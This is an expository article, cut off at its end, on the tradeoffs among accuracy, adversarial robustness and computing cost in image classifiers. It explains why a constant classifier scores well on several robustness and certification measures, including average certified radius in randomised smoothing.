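# Accuracy, robustness and computing cost in neural network design, and why a constant classifier is trivially robust

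## How accuracy, robustness and computing cost are measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them so that the function fits a collection of examples. Adversarial robustness is the network's ability to keep giving right answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Networks trained in the ordinary way have almost none. Different training can add some, but it usually leads to more mistakes on ordinary inputs and requires more computation. Researchers have studied this tradeoff mostly in image classifiers, where a small change is easy to define and wrong answers are easy to count.

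An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It computes a score for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.

### What the attacker may change

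Each pixel of a colour image consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, so it contains 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide each number by 255, which puts every value between 0 and 1.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. The size of a change is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

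In the ℓ∞ norm, the customary CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker may change a pixel value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and may shift all 3,072 values by up to this amount at once, each in either direction. The customary ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which lets an attacker move a single value by 127 levels or every value by about 2.3 levels. Moving every value by 8 levels produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so the ℓ∞ budget allows much longer changes than the ℓ2 budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted both figures from earlier work, along with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. All these budgets are meant to be small enough that the right label survives any permitted change.

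### Robust accuracy and prediction stability

An image x with correct label y counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier returns y on x + δ for every change δ within the attacker's budget. The budget allows δ = 0, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong cannot count, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Prediction stability removes this test's requirement that the label be correct. An image counts as stable if the classifier gives x + δ the same label as x for every δ within the budget.

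Suppose a network labels nine of ten images correctly, and an attack changes the labels of six of those nine. Clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 30%. Stability is the share of predictions, right or wrong, that no permitted change to the input can alter. It is 40% if the wrong label on the tenth image can't be altered, and 30% if it can. Stability is therefore never lower than robust accuracy, and it can be much higher. A classifier that returns the same label for every input has a stability of 100%.

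The difference matters because research on formal verification, which tries to prove properties of networks mathematically, defines its terms by stability. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision safe if the predicted class stays the same throughout a region around the input. They preferred this to the older measure, the probability of misclassification, because they wanted a property of a single decision. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, follow the same usage. They measure how far one can move from an input in any direction before the predicted label changes, and average that distance over a test set to score the whole network. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so a network that classifies a lorry as a frog, and does the same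 at every nearby point, has made a safe decision in this sense.

### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average. With θ for the weights and f for the network, their objective is:

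minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

The maximum inside the brackets represents an attacker, who looks for the permitted change to the image that raises the loss most. The trainer then looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change, which is the minimum outside the brackets. Training on images altered in this way is called adversarial training.

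Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. From a random starting point within the budget, the attack repeats one step:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign( ∇L ), −ε, +ε )

Here ∇L is the gradient at the current altered image, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the same amount α. Clipping then limits each value to within ε of the original. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses settings typical for CIFAR-10: ε of 8/255, α of 2/255 and ten steps. Each step shifts every value by two levels on the 0–255 scale. After the tenth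 step, the trainer shows the network the altered image with its original label and adjusts the weights.

Those ten steps account for most of the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measure it in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network from image to scores. An ordinary training iteration takes the equivalent of about three, because the backward pass that computes how to adjust the weights counts as two. An attack step takes about two, because its backward pass computes the gradient for the image only and not for the weights, so ten steps take about 20. Their training loss, TRADES, compares the network's outputs on the clean and the altered image. It adds one forward pass on the clean image for the attack, two more forward passes, and a double-sized backward pass that counts as four. The total is 27, nine times as much as an ordinary iteration. The plain objective above takes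 23, a little under eight times as much as an ordinary iteration.

### Attacks give upper bounds, proofs give lower ones

When an attack fails on an image, a better attack might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. How far it exceeds the true value depends on the attack.

Mądry and colleagues had reason to think the overstatement was small. For each of several test images, they started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own network. They reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and the public leaderboard now lists their entry at 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks.

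It did not hold for many other defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures of the standard attack to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. If a network's scores are very large, the probability of the predicted label rounds to 1 and the computed gradient rounds to 0, so the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes none of the network's decisions, and therefore not its robustness, but in one published defence it was enough to make the attack work again.

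Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

- projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts large and halves when progress stalls
- the same procedure with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect, aimed at nine wrong labels one after another
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
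- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and simply queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

RobustBench, a leaderboard built by Croce and colleagues, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack. The organisers run the test themselves and exclude designs on which it is unreliable: networks whose gradients are zero, networks with random components, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input. They also record any stronger attacks that others find, and rank each classifier by its lowest recorded robust accuracy. For example, one entry from 2020 has a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists it at 7.40% because a run of Square Attack with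 many more restarts reduced it to that level.

Certified accuracy counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly and there is a proof that no change within the budget alters the label. A proof technique may fail on an image whose label no attack within the budget could change, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

One kind of proof rests on the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit change of its input. If a network has constant L (a different quantity from the loss) in the ℓ2 norm, then moving the image by a distance r moves the list of scores by at most L·r. Let M be the margin, the gap between the score of the right label and that of its nearest rival. The gap is a difference of two scores, and when the list of scores moves by some distance, a difference of two entries can change by at most √2 times that distance.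 The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·r, and the prediction cannot change while r is below

M / (√2 · L).

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity as its certified radius. With a margin of 1.5 and a constant of 1, the radius is 1.06, well above the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With the same margin and a constant of 4, it is 0.27, and the certificate fails at that budget. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the radius, because the margin and the constant both grow tenfold. To be certified, a network must separate the classes by a wide margin while keeping its scores from changing quickly with the input, and these two requirements conflict.

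Robustness certificates based on a network's Lipschitz constant tend to be pessimistic. Computing the exact constant is intractable, so designers multiply the constants of the layers to get an upper bound. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if the network's true constant is much lower. Other certificates avoid this calculation, such as randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

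The gap between the two bounds varies with the network and the method. For one small network trained to make verification easier, RobustBench lists 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### Four measures of cost

The simplest measure of computing cost is the number of parameters, which determines how much memory the network's weights occupy. Training FLOPs are the arithmetic operations used to produce the network, and inference FLOPs are those used to label one input. Latency is the time the network takes to give an answer on a particular machine.

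A network can have fewer parameters than another and still require more operations. Convolutional layers, the main component of most image classifiers, apply the same few weights at every position in the picture. Doubling the height and width of the input therefore roughly quadruples the operations in those layers but adds no parameters.

Training FLOPs also depend on the number of images processed in training and the number of attack steps per image, neither of which can be determined from the finished network. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the training FLOPs of the previous record holder on CIFAR-10, but used a network a third of the size and trained it on more data. After training, the smaller network needs a third of the operations to label each image. Someone who trains a network once and then labels billions of images will care mainly about the operations per image.

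Latency also depends on the hardware. A processor can carry out many operations within a layer simultaneously, but it has to finish each layer before starting the next, and it may take longer to fetch numbers from memory than to compute with them. Versions of WideResNet, the family of networks most common in this research, are named by depth and width. The version with 82 layers and width 4 has 20 million parameters, and the one with 28 layers and width 12 has 53 million. On a chip with enough capacity to run wide layers in parallel, the 82-layer network can easily be slower despite having fewer parameters.

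### The undefended network

Measuring how much accuracy is lost to robustness also requires the clean accuracy of a comparable network without defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that papers on robust training rarely report this figure. The last row of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard gives one, a clean accuracy of 94.78% for an ordinarily trained WideResNet with 28 layers and width 10. Bunzel uses 96.0% for the same architecture, which makes the accuracy loss of every robust version appear 1.2 points larger.

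RobustBench lists an AutoAttack accuracy of 0.0% for the undefended network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and an older copy of the leaderboard shows the same result at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

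## Why a classifier that ignores its input cannot be attacked

A classifier that labels every image a frog computes f(x) = c for every input x, where c is the fixed label "frog". If an attacker replaces x with x + δ, the classifier still returns c, whatever δ is. Its prediction stability is therefore 100% at every perturbation budget and in every norm, even if the attacker can replace the whole image.

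The Lipschitz constant L of this classifier is zero because its scores are the same for every input. The Lipschitz certificate, M / (√2 · L), grows without limit as L approaches zero, so the classifier is certified robust at any distance on a photograph of a frog. On a photograph of a lorry, the margin M is negative because "lorry" scores below "frog", so there is no correct prediction to certify.

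A constant classifier is robust to every perturbation but inaccurate, as Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard noted early on in a footnote to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). Their main text describes the opposite case, a classifier with perfect accuracy and almost no robustness. The task is to tell small images of a vertical line from small images of a horizontal one. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in the vertical-line images and darker by a in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right from the brightness alone. An attacker can flip its answer with a change of ℓ2 length √d · a, where d is the number of pixels. For 25 pixels and a = 0.01, that length is 0.05, far too small to turn a vertical line into a horizontal one.

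Only a constant classifier is stable everywhere. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that any non-trivial classifier on real-valued inputs has a point at which it isn't robust, however small ε is. On a straight line from an input labeled "cat" to one labeled "dog", the label must change somewhere, and around that point inputs with different labels lie arbitrarily close together. Stored images have whole-number pixel values, but any image can still be turned into any other in steps that change each value by at most one level. If the two images have different labels, the label must change at one of those steps, so a non-constant classifier is unstable at some possible image for any ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 or more. Since a useful network must change its label somewhere, preferably where real images are rare, researchers measure robustness at test images and not over the whole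 input space.

### Three definitions of a successful attack

Whether the constant classifier counts as robust depends on what its answer has to match. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the main definitions in the literature into three groups. In the table, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the classifier's answer to it, and y(x) is the right label of the original input x. Adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which the attacker can find a successful x′ within the budget. The definitions differ only in the test for success, which determines the last two columns of the table. The "true labelling function" is an imaginary classifier that gives the right label to every possible input, altered or not.

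| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Risk of the constant classifier | Risk of the true labelling function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | 0 at every budget | share of inputs within ε of an input with a different right label |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ y(x) | its clean error, at every budget | the same share |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ y(x′) | its clean error at ε = 0, rising with the budget | 0 at every budget |

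Under prediction change, the constant classifier has a perfect score. Under corrupted instance, it fails on every image outside class c before the attacker does anything, and the attacker cannot cause any more failures. Under error region, the attacker can succeed. If c is "frog", the attacker can alter a picture of a frog until it really shows a cat, which makes the classifier's answer wrong. The more frog pictures the budget allows the attacker to convert, the higher the risk, up to 100%.

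The true labelling function has zero error-region risk because its answer is right wherever the attacker moves the input. Diochnos and colleagues point out that it can still have a high risk under the other two definitions. If a permitted change moves an image across a real class boundary, the label should change, but both definitions count that new label as a successful attack. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) notes that a constant function is robust over all inputs but may be inaccurate, while the ground truth is accurate but may not be robust once ε is large enough.

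Diochnos and colleagues also compared the definitions on a learning problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs are strings of random bits. The true rule answers "yes" if certain bits are all 1, and the learner produces a rule of the same form. Suppose the true rule uses 5 bits and the learned rule uses those 5 and 45 others. Fifty random bits are practically never all 1, so the learned rule is effectively a constant "no". Its clean error is about 3%, because the right answer is "yes" for one input in 32.

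In their experiments, the average number of bits an attacker had to flip under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions was about half the length of the learned rule, which would be 25 here. Under the error-region definition, it was about half the length of the shorter rule, so 2 or 3. The attacker sets the five bits in the true rule to 1, which makes the right answer "yes", but the classifier still returns "no". They note that FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm, produces this kind of overlong rule for many true rules. A nearly constant classifier can therefore have a low clean error and a high robustness score under two of the three definitions, even though an attacker can make it err by flipping only a few bits.

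Error-region risk would be the natural choice, but Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) observe in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that it usually can't be measured, because the correct labels for the altered inputs are unavailable. The usual limits on how much an image may be altered are meant to keep its correct label unchanged, and when they do, corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk are equal.

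Robust accuracy is 100% minus corrupted-instance risk, and prediction stability is 100% minus prediction-change risk. Wang and colleagues chose the corrupted-instance test for their own measure, which concerns random noise, partly because a trivial network that always makes the same wrong prediction can satisfy a measure based on prediction change.

### Robust error is natural error plus boundary error

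With the corrupted-instance test, robust error splits exactly into two parts. Take any image that counts towards it. Either the classifier mislabels the image as it stands, or it labels the image correctly and some change within the budget makes it wrong. No image belongs to both groups, which gives the decomposition that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used:

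robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Zhang and colleagues state the identity for two classes, but the same reasoning applies to any number of classes.

A constant classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero. CIFAR-10 has equally many test images in each of its ten classes, so a classifier that always predicts "frog" has 10% clean accuracy and 10% robust accuracy. The table compares this classifier, at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with two networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, the undefended WideResNet and the small network whose training made it easier to verify.

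| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet | 5.22% | 94.78% | 100% | 0% |
| Small verified network | 55.27% | 12.09% | 67.36% | 32.64% |
| Constant classifier | 90% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

The constant classifier has higher robust accuracy than a network that labels nearly 95% of ordinary photographs correctly, and it would outrank the 2020 entry that RobustBench lists at 7.40%. For handwritten digits, Eykholt and colleagues measured 0% accuracy under attack for a standard classifier, whereas always answering with the same digit would get about a tenth of the images right.

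A constant classifier has 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and any serious defence does better. This figure depends on the data, though. With a thousand equally common classes, it falls to 0.1%. If 95% of the inputs belong to one class, as might happen in fraud detection, always answering with that class gives 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, so reporting both figures doesn't reveal that the classifier ignores its input. Robust accuracy should therefore be compared with the share of the most common class.

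Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the constant classifier has the best possible robust accuracy. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width ε, and the correct label alternates from one strip to the next. The classifier that follows the strips exactly has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a neighbouring strip, so its boundary error is 100%. The classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

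Under the error-region definition, the classifier that follows the strips instead has the lower risk, at 0%. The constant classifier has a risk of 100%, because the attacker can move any positive point into a negative strip. Zhang and colleagues derived a training loss, TRADES, from the decomposition. In this example, minimizing that loss also leads toward the constant classifier as the weight on its robustness term grows.

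### Measures on which the constant classifier wins

A constant classifier is useful for testing robustness measures. If it gets a perfect score on a measure, a real network's score can also improve when the network becomes slightly more like a constant classifier.

One such measure is the drop in accuracy under attack, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. By the decomposition, this drop equals the boundary error. It is zero for the constant classifier and 94.78 points for the undefended WideResNet. The drop can also mislead in a comparison of two ordinary networks. Suppose one has 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy, and the other has 60% and 45%. The second network's drop is half as large, but it labels fewer images correctly both with and without an attack.

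Attack success rate has the same flaw if it means the share of images whose predicted label the attack changed. The constant classifier's rate is then zero, even if only the images it first classified correctly are counted. Eykholt and colleagues define an adversarial example in roughly this way, as an altered input that changes the classifier's prediction from correct to wrong, and by that definition a constant classifier has no adversarial examples. The rate is informative if it means the share of all images that end up with a wrong label, which is 90% for the constant classifier on CIFAR-10.

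A constant classifier can score well even more easily when a measure averages distances, because a few images can outweigh all the others, whereas in a count each image adds at most one. Fawzi and colleagues measured robustness as the average size of the smallest change that switches the predicted label. No change switches a constant classifier's label, so its average is infinite. Using the true labels would not fix this. Fawzi and colleagues mention an earlier measure based on the smallest change that causes a misclassification. For a constant classifier, that distance is zero on images it already gets wrong and infinite on those it gets right, so the average is still infinite.

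### Randomised smoothing and its radius

This weakness of averages has affected research on randomised smoothing, a method that certifies a distance for each image separately. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary base classifier f. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image x, run f on many noisy copies, and return the label that comes up most often. Let p be the probability that f gives this winning label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no change to x with an ℓ2 length below

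R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, a p of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a p of 0.99 gives 1.16. At p = 0.5 the radius is zero.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues fix a change δ and consider every base classifier that returns the winning label with probability p around x. The one that δ harms most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre of the noise towards that boundary by ‖δ‖ lowers the probability of the winning label from p to

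Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This probability stays above one half, and the label keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because a slightly longer change alters the answer for the classifier with the flat boundary.

The radius grows without limit as p approaches 1. Gaussian noise has some chance of moving an image to any region of the input space, so p equals 1 only if f returns the same label almost everywhere. The radius is therefore infinite only if the base classifier is effectively constant.

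Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses a lower bound that Cohen and colleagues estimate from n noisy copies, allowing a small probability α, usually 0.001, that the bound is too high. If all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound is α^(1/n), because any smaller p would produce a unanimous vote with probability less than α. The largest radius that n copies can certify is therefore σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), which is about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies, the usual number in research. This cap rises very slowly with n, so certifying large radii takes a lot of computation.

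### Average certified radius

Since 2020, many papers on smoothing have summarised a classifier by its average certified radius. This is the mean of R over the test set, counting R as zero for each image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. Unlike prediction stability, this measure depends on the correct labels, but Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a constant classifier can score arbitrarily high on it.

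The proof takes a few lines. If there are K classes, the most common one contains at least 1/K of the test images. Let the classifier always return that class. On each of those images the answer is right and every noisy copy gets the same label, so the certified radius is the maximum, σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The other images add zero. The average is then at least

(σ / K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

As n grows, α^(1/n) approaches 1, so Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) grows without limit. For any target M, an n larger than log α / log Φ(MK/σ) is enough to exceed it.

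Sun and colleagues work through a case with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. They compare the constant classifier with a base classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly.

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | p = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

After the majority vote, the competitor labels every image correctly, and the constant classifier gets half of them wrong. Yet the constant classifier has the higher average certified radius at 50 copies, the lower at 100, and the higher again from 200 onward, although neither classifier has changed. The competitor's average can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) (1.28), while the constant classifier's reaches 1.9 at 100,000 copies and continues to rise.

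The theorem matters less in practice when there are more classes. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies per image, the constant classifier's average would be about 0.38. Sun and colleagues list 0.534 for the simplest real method, which trains the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise. The constant classifier would need about 150 million copies per image to reach that figure, so it won't top a ten-class comparison by accident.

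The more practical problem is that, in real networks, the measure can give as much credit for making an easy image slightly safer as for correcting a misclassified one. Sun and colleagues calculate that, at σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an image adds about as much to its radius as raising p from 0 to 0.76. An image adds nothing if the base classifier labels fewer than half of its noisy copies correctly, so a training method can abandon it without lowering the score.

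Existing training methods do show this tendency. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 for Gaussian training, for two methods that raised the average, and for a method that Sun and colleagues designed to exploit the measure. At radius 0, the smoothed classifier only has to classify the unaltered image correctly.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
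|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

CAT-RS gained nearly 15 points at radius 1.0 and lost more than 6 at radius 0. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, every method that raised the average had lower accuracy at radius 0 than Gaussian training at all three noise levels. The losses were on hard images, those with a low p. Sun and colleagues also used the size of the gradients to measure how strongly easy and hard images affect the network's weights in training. An easy image's gradient was 0.45 times as large as a hard one's under Gaussian training and 4.28 times as large under CAT-RS.

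To test whether neglecting hard images was enough to raise the average certified radius, they discarded the images with a low p partway through Gaussian training. They also sampled the easiest of the rest more often and searched for noise that would still fool the network on them. This produced the highest average on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, even with 42% of the training images discarded at σ = 1.

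The earlier progress is still real. The newer methods certify many more images at large radii, and someone who needs those radii should prefer them. But they do better on easy images at the expense of hard ones, and the average certified radius hides that loss. The field has also relied heavily on this average. Sun and colleagues found ten smoothing papers at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that claimed a new best result with a customised network, and seven of them based the claim on it alone.

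For comparisons with a fixed number of noisy copies, they recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, with the best σ for each. If the number of copies varies, they recommend publishing the whole distribution of p, the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy of an image correctly. This distribution can be drawn as a curve showing, for each value from 0.5 to 1, the share of test images whose p is at least that high. Readers can use the curve to work out certified accuracy for any number of copies without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with only 100 copies, at σ = 1 and α = 0.01, requires a p of about 0.81. Their CIFAR-10 model reaches that on 31.6% of images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy.

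A constant classifier is easy to recognise on such a plot because its curve is flat, at 10% on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues count one model as better than another only if its curve is higher for every p from 0.5 to 1, and in many pairs neither model meets this standard. Their own record-setting model doesn't meet it against plain Gaussian training. At σ = 0.5, their model is the worst of the seven they compared wherever p is below 0.75.

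## How large perturbation budgets favour a constant answer

On Zhang and colleagues' alternating strips, the classifier that always predicts "positive" has the best possible robust accuracy. These data are artificial, but a constant classifier is also optimal in this sense for two classes with ordinary bell-shaped distributions once the perturbation budget is large enough.

Suppose each input is a single number x. Inputs in the positive class follow a normal distribution with mean +μ and standard deviation σ, and inputs in the negative class follow one with mean −μ and the same σ. A share p of all inputs belongs to the positive class. A classifier answers "positive" when x is above a threshold t and "negative" otherwise.

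Without an attacker, the threshold with the fewest errors is the point where positive and negative inputs are equally frequent:

t = −σ² · ln( p/(1−p) ) / (2μ).

When the classes are equally common, the threshold is zero, halfway between their means. If positives are more common, the threshold moves towards the negative class, because the additional positives classified correctly outnumber the additional negatives misclassified.

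An attacker with budget ε lowers positive inputs and raises negative ones. A positive input survives only if x − ε is still above t, so its class might as well have had the mean μ − ε. The negative class likewise behaves as if its mean were −(μ − ε). The robust problem is therefore the ordinary problem with the two means closer together, and for ε below μ its best threshold is

t = −σ² · ln( p/(1−p) ) / (2(μ − ε)).

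As ε approaches μ, the denominator approaches zero. If positives are more common, the threshold then tends to minus infinity and the classifier labels every input positive. The table shows this for μ = σ = 1 and p = 0.75.

| Budget ε | Best threshold | Inputs labelled negative | Clean error | Robust error | Robust error of the ε = 0 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 | 21.4% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
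| 0.25 | −0.73 | 18.3% | 13.0% | 17.5% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | −1.10 | 12.9% | 14.8% | 22.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.8 | −2.75 | 1.0% | 24.0% | 25.0% | 32.9% |
| 1.0 | none | 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 39.6% |

At ε = 0.5, the robust rule makes about two more mistakes than the original rule per hundred clean inputs and nearly two fewer per hundred attacked inputs. At ε = 0.8, it is almost constant. It labels 1% of inputs negative, although 25% are negative, and its robust error is less than 0.02 points below the constant classifier's.

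Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) prove in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that no classifier can beat this threshold. An attacker effectively adds a margin of width ε to every side of the region where the classifier errs. Among all regions that contain a given share of a normal distribution, a half-line gains the least probability when enlarged this way, so a complicated boundary only gives the attacker more places to cross it. The theorem also covers inputs with many dimensions, where the length of the mean vector replaces μ. It assumes complete knowledge of the two distributions, so a larger network, more data or more computation can't remove the tradeoff.

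The attacker has the same effect on the threshold as multiplying ln( p/(1−p) ) in the formula by 1/(1 − ε/μ). With three positives for every negative and ε = 0.5, the best robust threshold is the one an ordinary classifier would use if positives outnumbered negatives nine to one. At ε = 0.8, the equivalent ratio is 243 to one.

With equally common classes, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold stays at zero for every ε below μ. The classifier with the highest clean accuracy is then also the most robust. Its robust error still rises with the budget, from 15.9% at ε = 0 to 30.9% at ε = 0.5 and 50% at ε = 1, where a constant answer does equally well. At larger budgets the constant answer is better. At ε = 1.5, its robust error is still 50%, while the threshold at zero has a robust error of 69.1%.

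In *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove a related result for two classes with any smooth distributions on a line, not just bell curves, and an attacker who shifts the parameters of those distributions. They define sensitivity as the largest rate at which accuracy changes with any one parameter. Under mild assumptions, moving the boundaries of the most accurate classifier slightly can always reduce its sensitivity. Accuracy is at its peak at the original boundaries and therefore locally flat, so a small move lowers it by almost nothing, while sensitivity changes in proportion to the move. Similarly, in the table, switching to the best threshold for ε = 0.25 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.3 points.

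### Losing one class at a time

With more than two classes, a classifier can stop giving some answers, one by one, before it becomes constant. Dobriban and colleagues place a third class between the other two and give the three classes shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. If the class means are −1, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1, the best clean classifier answers "middle" for inputs between −0.35 and +0.35 and has a clean error of 39.8%.

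If the attacker can move inputs by up to 0.4, it can push every input out of the middle band, because the band is 0.69 wide and every point in it lies within 0.4 of an edge. The band therefore adds nothing to robust accuracy, and it makes the classes on either side easier to attack. Deleting the band, so that the classifier never answers "middle", lowers the robust error from 58.0% to 49.2% and raises the clean error only to 41.1%.

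For classifiers that divide the line into three intervals, they prove that the best middle band is either absent or more than 2ε wide. A slight change in how common the middle class is can therefore remove the whole band at once. They expect similar jumps in problems with more classes.

### When a constant beats the truth

The normal distributions overlap, so even the classifier with the best clean accuracy makes mistakes. A constant can also beat a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean inputs, as it does on the alternating strips. For example, the input could be a string of random bits, and the right label could be the parity of certain bits, meaning whether an odd number of them are 1. Flipping any one of those bits changes the right label.

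An attacker who may flip one bit can always change the answer of a classifier that computes parity perfectly. This classifier therefore has a risk of 100% under the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the answer with the original input's label. A constant classifier has a risk of 50%, as Gourdeau (2023) points out in the doctoral thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*.

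No classifier can have robust accuracy above 50%. The strings can be grouped into pairs that differ only in one of the relevant bits. The strings in a pair have opposite labels, and the attacker can turn either into the other. To be robustly right on one string, a classifier must give that string's label to both, which makes it wrong on the other.

Gourdeau proves that a constant classifier also has a lower risk than the true rule when the true rule answers "yes" only if k chosen bits are all 1. An attacker who can flip one bit defeats the true rule on every "yes" input, by switching off one of the k bits, and on every input with exactly one of those bits at 0, by switching that bit on. The true rule's risk is therefore (k + 1)/2^k. A constant "no" fails only on the "yes" inputs, so its risk is 1/2^k. For k = 5, these risks are 18.8% and 3.1%.

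The true rule has zero risk in both examples under the error-region definition, which uses the altered input's own label. Gourdeau writes that as the budget grows to cover every possible input, the best classifier becomes a constant under the corrupted-instance definition and the true rule under the error-region definition. Zero corrupted-instance risk is possible only if balls drawn around inputs from different classes, with the budget as their radius, do not overlap. Gourdeau therefore thinks the corrupted-instance definition relies on a strong assumption about the data, such as a margin between the classes.

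### The noise level in randomised smoothing

Some ordinary design settings move a network closer to a constant classifier, usually without the designer intending it. One is σ, the standard deviation of the noise in randomised smoothing. Cohen and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet at each of three noise levels and ran the certification procedure on 500 test images for each level. For each level, the table gives the clean accuracy and the certified accuracy at one radius where that level worked best.

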